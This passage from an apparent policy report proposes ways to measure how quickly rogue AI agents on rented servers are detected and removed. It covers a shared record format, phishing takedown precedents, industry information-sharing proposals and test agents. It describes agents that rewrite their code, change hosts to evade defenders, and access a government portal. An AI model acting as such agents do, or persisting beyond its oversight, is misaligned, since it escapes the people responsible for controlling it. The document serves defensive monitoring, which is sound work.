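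Some early evidence supports this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to have a language model rewrite its source code every hour. They also cite an experiment in which two models working together produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked alone. But they say policymakers have almost no empirical basis for judging how autonomous attacks are changing the threat, so much of their case is a forecast.

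The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hutchins is right that speed and autonomy are not new, but the worms he cites followed the fixed playbook. WannaCry's copies shared a kill switch, and activating it stopped the ransomware everywhere. The worm itself still spreads, so the number of infected machines would be a poor measure of the harm it does. Malware that changes its code is not new either, since Dorkbot's files changed weekly. An agent would be new if it also changed its hosts, its way of earning money and its habits whenever defenders learned to recognise them.

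If Hutchins is right, all five measures should work about as well for agents as for botnets. If IAPS is right, the two reappearance measures degrade most, because they depend on recognising the same lineage twice. Takedown time should be less affected, since switching off a rented server works the same way however clever the program on it is. To measure the cooperative share, investigators need only recognise an agent once and identify its host. If agents spread their work across many companies, the share of agents with no cooperative provider becomes the more useful version of that measure. Detection lag would matter more and be harder to measure.

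### A ranking

For revealing a real change in the balance, the measures rank roughly as follows:

1. The cooperative share of newly discovered servers, published with the number at each kind of host. It moves first, needs fewer cases than the tail of the survival curve and holds up on either view of the criminal precedent. It can't prove that the population is growing, but a sustained fall is a good reason to look.
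2. Detection lag. It would come first if defenders could measure it for every copy, because they can't interpret a change in takedown time without it. A recorded rise deserves attention if the mix of cases and the methods of detection have stayed the same, since growth in the population pushes the recorded figure down. A recorded fall is less reliable for the same reason.
3. Takedown time, as a full survival curve for each type of case. It is the easiest to measure and the best test of whether hosts respond. The median alone would rank last, because it can stay almost still while the population starts to grow.
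4. The reappearance share. It is the only one of the five that bears directly on whether removals last, but it depends on investigators' skill at recognising agents that may be changing to avoid them.
5. Reappearance time. It has the same problem and leaves out the lineages that never return, and a change in it can't move R above or below 1. It is still worth collecting for the victims of a persistent agent, who need to know how long they have before the next attack.

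## Collecting the figures consistently across organisations

No single organisation observes an agent's server for its whole lifetime. Suppose an AI laboratory identifies a server as run by a rogue agent at noon on 1 March, and an outside monitor finds the same server at noon on 2 March. Nobody tells the host until noon on 3 March, and the host suspends the server at midnight that night. Each counts from when it learned of the server, so the laboratory records a takedown time of 60 hours, the monitor 36 and the host 12.

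Each organisation correctly timed the removal from when it learned of the server. The takedown time is 60 hours, counted from the first discovery by any defender, and the host's 12 hours is its response time. But if the three organisations sent only their results to a shared database, the database would contain three cases with a mean of 36 hours instead of one case of 60. If the laboratory then left the scheme, the mean would fall to 24 hours, although nothing about the takedown had changed.

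Organisations can avoid this by sharing the dates themselves and leaving the subtraction until later.

### A minimum shared record

The table proposes a minimum record for each piece of infrastructure, filled in for the example.

| Field | In the example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Noon, 20 February | Mistaking earlier discovery for slower removal |
| Discovery | Noon, 1 March | Starting the clock when a later observer finds the server |
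| Report | Noon, 3 March | Blaming the host for days when it knew nothing |
| Removal | Midnight at the end of 3 March | Counting a restart or a network fault as a takedown |
| Who observed each time | Host, laboratory, host, host | Treating an outsider's estimate like an entry in the host's logs |
| Type of infrastructure | Rented virtual server | Averaging servers with accounts and wallets |
| Provider | The host, and any reseller | Missing a move to hosts that ignore reports |
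| Reason the case ended | Suspended by the host | Crediting hosts with servers that agents abandoned |
| Lineage link and confidence | Possible match with one earlier case | Counting a doubtful return as a certain one |
| Date last checked | 2 April, still offline | Assuming that an agent stayed away when nobody looked |

An exact removal time can be misleading if the observer checked only occasionally. For example, a monitor that checks a server at noon each day might find it up on 3 March and down on 4 March. One organisation might record the first failed check as the removal time and another the midpoint, so their figures would differ by 12 hours. It is better to record both the last time the server was seen up and the first time it was seen down, so that analysts can apply one convention to every organisation's data.

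The type of infrastructure matters because defenders can remove one part and leave another running. *Dead Phish*, a study of deactivated phishing sites, notes that impersonated institutions commonly disable only the DNS records that lead visitors to a site. The machine behind the domain name may keep running, and an agent that only makes outgoing calls might be unaffected by the loss of the name.

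The record should include the kind of evidence for each lineage link as well as the confidence level, following the linking rules set out earlier. If investigators later learn that thousands of unrelated agents share a template, they can downgrade every link based on that template.

Analysts can tell which cases are usable from the date last checked. If defenders looked for a removed agent for only two days, the case is censored, and analysts can't count the agent as having stayed away for a month.

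#### The Medicare portal

The dates can be months apart. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

These dates put the detection lag between 32 and 91 days and the reporting delay between 10 and 40 days. If the government had secured the portal within a day of the notice, it could truthfully have reported a one-day response to an intrusion that was at least ten weeks old. A database with a single "incident date" could place the case in the second quarter, when the access took place, or in the third, when OpenAI discovered it and gave notice.

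The case also shows that a record should name whoever received the report, because telling the victim, here the Australian government, isn't the same as telling the company that can switch the agent off. OpenAI could act against its own agent from the day it discovered the access. If an independent agent had done the same thing from a rented server, the server would have kept running after the government was notified, until somebody also told the host.

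### What separate lists hide

Keeping separate lists can also make removal slower. Banks often hire specialist companies to get phishing sites taken down, and in the 2000s these companies did not share their lists of sites. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, studied six months of lists from several sources, including two takedown companies. They monitored each site to see when it went down, and compared the sites that the responsible company knew about with those it learned of late or never.

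*Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post announcing the paper, reports that sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them after somebody else did. It was "somewhat of a mystery" why the sites unknown to the company came down at all. The researchers' best guess was that somebody had complained directly to the internet providers.

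*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, the slides from a 2008 talk by Moore and Clayton, gives the figures for October to December 2007. The table covers sites that impersonated clients of two takedown companies, A and B. The other lists of phishing sites came from a brand owner, from PhishTank and from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body.

| Who knew of the site | A's clients: sites | Mean lifetime (hours) | B's clients: sites | Mean lifetime (hours) |
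|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the responsible company | 2,267 | 13 | 1,540 | 16 |
| The responsible company first, then others | 395 | 39 | 443 | 26 |
| Others first, then the responsible company | 2,225 | 51 | 80 | 31 |
| Only others | 2,219 | 112 | 115 | 43 |

Company A never learned of 31% of the sites that impersonated its clients, and it learned of another 31% late. The sites it missed lasted about four days longer than the sites only it knew about.

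The effect of learning late is harder to judge. Sites that A learned of late lasted 38 hours longer than those only A knew about, but a site that stays up longer has more time to appear on a second list. The sites that A found first and others found later are a fairer comparison, because they also appeared on more than one list. The sites A learned of late lasted only about 12 hours longer than these. The same bias may make the two-day figure from the full study too high. It should matter less for the sites that A never learned of, because those are compared with sites that only A knew about.

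The figures also show what the two companies would have concluded from their own records. Suppose each had timed only the sites it knew of, starting when it learned of them:

| | Mean by the company's own clock | Mean from the first sighting by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| A's clients | about 14 hours | 57 hours |
| B's clients | about 19 hours | 20 hours |

By its own timings, A would have looked faster than B. On the combined lists, sites that impersonated A's clients lasted nearly three times as long as those that impersonated B's. This doesn't prove that A was worse at its job, because its clients attracted more than three times as many phishing sites. But a bank choosing between the two on their own figures could not have seen this difference.

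Rogue agents could easily cause the same problem. A model provider might recognise an agent from its requests and close its account without telling the host. The agent's server would stay online and could call another model. The provider would record a fast removal that doesn't appear in the host's records.

### Formats and proposals that could carry the record

Organisations could use STIX, an existing standard language for exchanging information about cyber threats. It can describe a piece of infrastructure, when it was first and last seen, and who saw it. It can also link two items and give the link a confidence score from 0 to 100, which suits a lineage link. It has no standard field for when a host received a report or why a server went down, but users can add these through an extension.

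VERIS, a vocabulary from Verizon's data breach research for describing security incidents, handles time better. It covers how long an intrusion took to succeed, how long the victim took to discover it and how long containment took. However, it describes each incident in terms of its victim, and a rogue agent that rents a server and harms nobody doesn't have one. The simplest choice is probably STIX with a small extension for the missing dates.

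A format is of little use unless somebody fills it in. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed two ways to share information about agents that carry out cyberattacks.

#### An alert standard

The first proposal, an Agent Security Alert Standard, is a common format for public warnings. Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that existing warnings often name a product without the model version and give too little detail for other defenders to act on. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI had carried out 80–90% of one spying campaign, but did not explain how it measured this.

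Under the standard, an alert would name the exact model, the software that coordinated the agents and the degree of automation. It would also describe the agent's methods and tools. Mittelsteadt and colleagues prioritise these over internet addresses and file hashes, which an agent can change quickly.

That order makes sense for detecting the next attack. For measurement, defenders still need the address, because it identifies the host and helps show whether two reports concern the same server. The alerts would help most with the type of infrastructure and the lineage link. But the proposed contents don't include the reason a case ended, the date of the last check, or separate times for discovery, report and removal. The standard's rules on timeliness concern how soon a company should publish.

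#### An exchange

The other proposal, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, would be a permanent organisation that collects signals from model providers and cloud companies, warns those at risk and helps coordinate a response. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to share data about fraud and scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the shared signals were new to the organisations that received them. This suggests that separate lists still have large gaps, as they did in 2007.

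Members of the agent exchange might install sensors that send data automatically. Mittelsteadt and colleagues take this idea from CRISP, a programme in which electricity companies send network data to a central team in near real time. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. Similar sensors at model providers could record when an agent first made a request and when anybody first flagged it, which would help establish start and discovery times.

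The exchange would be less useful for recording how cases end. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote about detection and left the requirements for stopping agents to further research. If the exchange stored only signals of activity, its records would not distinguish a server that a host suspended from one that its agent abandoned. Members would therefore have to go back to each case, record why it ended and keep checking whether the agent had reappeared. This takes more staff time than sending an alert, so it is the work most likely to lapse without funding.

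Both proposals also cover agents that criminals direct, and could miss rogue agents that attack nobody. To produce a figure for rogue agents alone, organisations would need to record who controls each agent, with "unknown" as an option.

Who publishes the results also matters, because industry would lead the exchange and hosting companies could end up overseeing figures on their own response times. Bollinger and colleagues instead recommend a monitoring body independent of frontier AI developers and funded from outside the industry. They think outsiders would have a low chance of seeing an agent replicate across infrastructure, but a high chance with regulatory access to companies' data. The two ideas could be combined, with the exchange collecting the records and an independent body calculating the figures.

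Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed an alert standard and an exchange, both still at an early stage in May 2026. They suggested that an industry group, such as the Agentic AI Foundation or the Frontier Model Forum, start work on the standard and that the US Congress commission a plan for the exchange.

### Duplicates, privacy and competition

A shared database would receive several reports of the same server. If 700 million signals include repeated sightings of the same scam, the total is a poor measure of how many scams there are. Analysts could merge two reports if they list the same address and their observation periods overlap. The address alone isn't enough, because a host may give it to another customer a week after suspending the agent. The merged record should keep the times of the earliest discovery and the earliest report to the host.

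It should also keep the name of every observer. If analysts simply delete duplicates, they lose the overlap between lists that capture-recapture needs.

Customer privacy is less of an obstacle to measurement than to detection. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that data for detecting agents may include chat logs and records of a model's reasoning. The minimum record needs neither, but an internet address or wallet can still identify a customer, who may be innocent.

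If members replaced each IP address with its hash, they could match reports of the same address, but anyone could recover the IPv4 addresses, which most servers still use. There are only about 4.3 billion of these, so a computer can hash them all within minutes and compare the results with the reported hashes. Hashing wallet addresses has the same weakness, because blockchains publish them.

A keyed hash adds a secret number to the calculation, so outsiders can't build the lookup table. The keyholder still can, so members have to trust whoever that is. Changing the key every year would limit the damage from a leak, but codes from different years would not match. An agent that returned with the same wallet after a long absence could then look new unless the keyholder had kept the old key.

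Competition may be harder to deal with. Moore and Clayton proposed that takedown companies share their lists. Eric Olson, a vice president at one such company, Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the blog post. He argued that finding phishing sites takes heavy investment, and that if the best companies had to give their results to weaker rivals, they would put their money into other products and leave banks with the worst providers.

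Olson had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the worry about incentives is reasonable. In their post, Moore and Clayton had argued that banks would gain most from sharing and might be able to insist on it, since they pay for the takedowns. They roughly estimated that the lack of sharing between just two companies put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that Moore tried and failed to persuade takedown companies to share.

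*The Phish Market Protocol*, by Moran and Moore, describes a way for rival companies to trade the addresses of phishing sites. The company that finds a site first tells the other which bank the site impersonates. If the bank is a client of the second company, that company can learn the address. In either case, it sends back an encrypted token, worth one if the address was useful and new to it and zero otherwise. The first company can't tell the tokens apart, so it never learns who its rival's clients are. It can still add up the encrypted tokens and receive a provably correct total, which sets the payment. On two companies' lists from April 2009, the protocol added an average of five seconds per address.

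Two security companies could use a similar protocol to trade the addresses of agents' servers. This would help them remove servers sooner, but it wouldn't let them count distinct cases, because the protocol is designed to hide which addresses they have in common.

Some sharing developed later. PortSwigger's *Can threat data exchanges offer a vaccine for cyber-attacks?* reports that the security company Group-IB joined the APWG's eCrime Exchange, which gives members access to phishing addresses and other threat data. A simpler option for statistics is a delay. A company could keep its discoveries to itself for 30 days and then submit the full record. It would keep most of its commercial advantage, and the figures would be only a month late. Reports to hosts could not be delayed in this way because they have to go out at once.

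#### Companies that look worse because they report more

Suppose one host searches its own machines, finds 40 rogue agents and removes each within an hour. It also receives ten outside reports and takes three days to handle each. A second host never searches, but it also receives ten outside reports and takes three days to handle each. The first host appears to have five times as many rogue agents, so ranking hosts by count would make it look worse because it searched.

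A table of average takedown times would have the opposite fault. The first host's mean would be about 15 hours and the second's 72, although they respond equally fast when somebody contacts them. Publishing separate figures for agents that hosts found themselves and agents that outsiders reported would show both facts. A host also couldn't hide the ten outside cases by refusing to submit its own records, because the record names the provider and each observer.

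Companies may still fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues consider legal certainty essential, since antitrust and privacy law can discourage sharing. Legally protecting records submitted in good faith would help, as would publishing figures for groups of hosts until each host has enough cases for a fair comparison.

#### When a definition changes

Organisations will probably have to change their definitions as they learn how rogue agents behave. If a group of hosts starts measuring takedown time from discovery instead of from the report, the figure for the server in the opening example rises from 12 hours to 60. If the hosts have recorded both the discovery and report times, analysts can recalculate the earlier years and keep one continuous series. Organisations should therefore label each published figure with the version of the definitions they used.

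Recalculation can't recover cases that nobody recorded. If hosts at first ignore forgotten agents and later include them, the old figures will still omit the earlier ones. It would be safer to record doubtful cases from the beginning, label them as doubtful, and decide later which ones to count.

### Test agents with known start times

Even if two hosts keep records in the same way, they may receive such different cases that their response times aren't comparable. Researchers could compare them fairly by placing harmless test agents with hosts that agree to take part. They would rent ordinary servers and run the same simple program on each, such as one that calls a model every few minutes and stores the replies. The program would have a small fixed budget, no means of copying itself and a set shutdown date. A few managers at each host would know about the trial, but the staff who handle abuse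 reports would not know when to expect a test.

For the first two weeks, the researchers would say nothing and see whether the host noticed the server. They would then send a standard report and time the response. Because they would know exactly when each server started, they could measure the true detection lag, which is the hardest figure to get for a real agent. They could also vary one thing at a time, such as whether the report arrives on a weekday or a weekend.

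By the log-rank formula given earlier, a trial would need about 65 removals, or 33 at each host, to detect that one host removes servers at half the rate of another. With ten removals at each, it could reliably detect a difference only if one host's removal rate was about three and a half times the other's.

Test agents could also show how much outside monitors miss. If researchers run 40 test servers and the monitors find 12, the estimated detection rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 18% to 45%. This avoids an important weakness of capture-recapture, because the researchers know the true total. The result would apply only to real agents that were about as easy to find. An agent that hid its traffic would be harder to detect, so 30% is probably too high for the agents that matter most.

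Each test in the trial also takes time that abuse staff could spend on real cases, and an outside monitor might add a test server to its list of rogue agents. The researchers should therefore register every test in advance with whoever runs the shared database, who can then exclude it from the published figures. Staff may also work faster for a while if they know a trial is under way.

The hosts that agree to take part in a trial will mostly be ones that expect to do well. The trial could show which of them responds fastest and whether a new procedure helps, but it couldn't show how long an agent would last at a host that ignores reports. Researchers could rent servers from such a host without telling it about the trial, but they might be breaking the law, and they would be paying a company that may serve criminals. Defenders would have to rely on records of real cases for those hosts.
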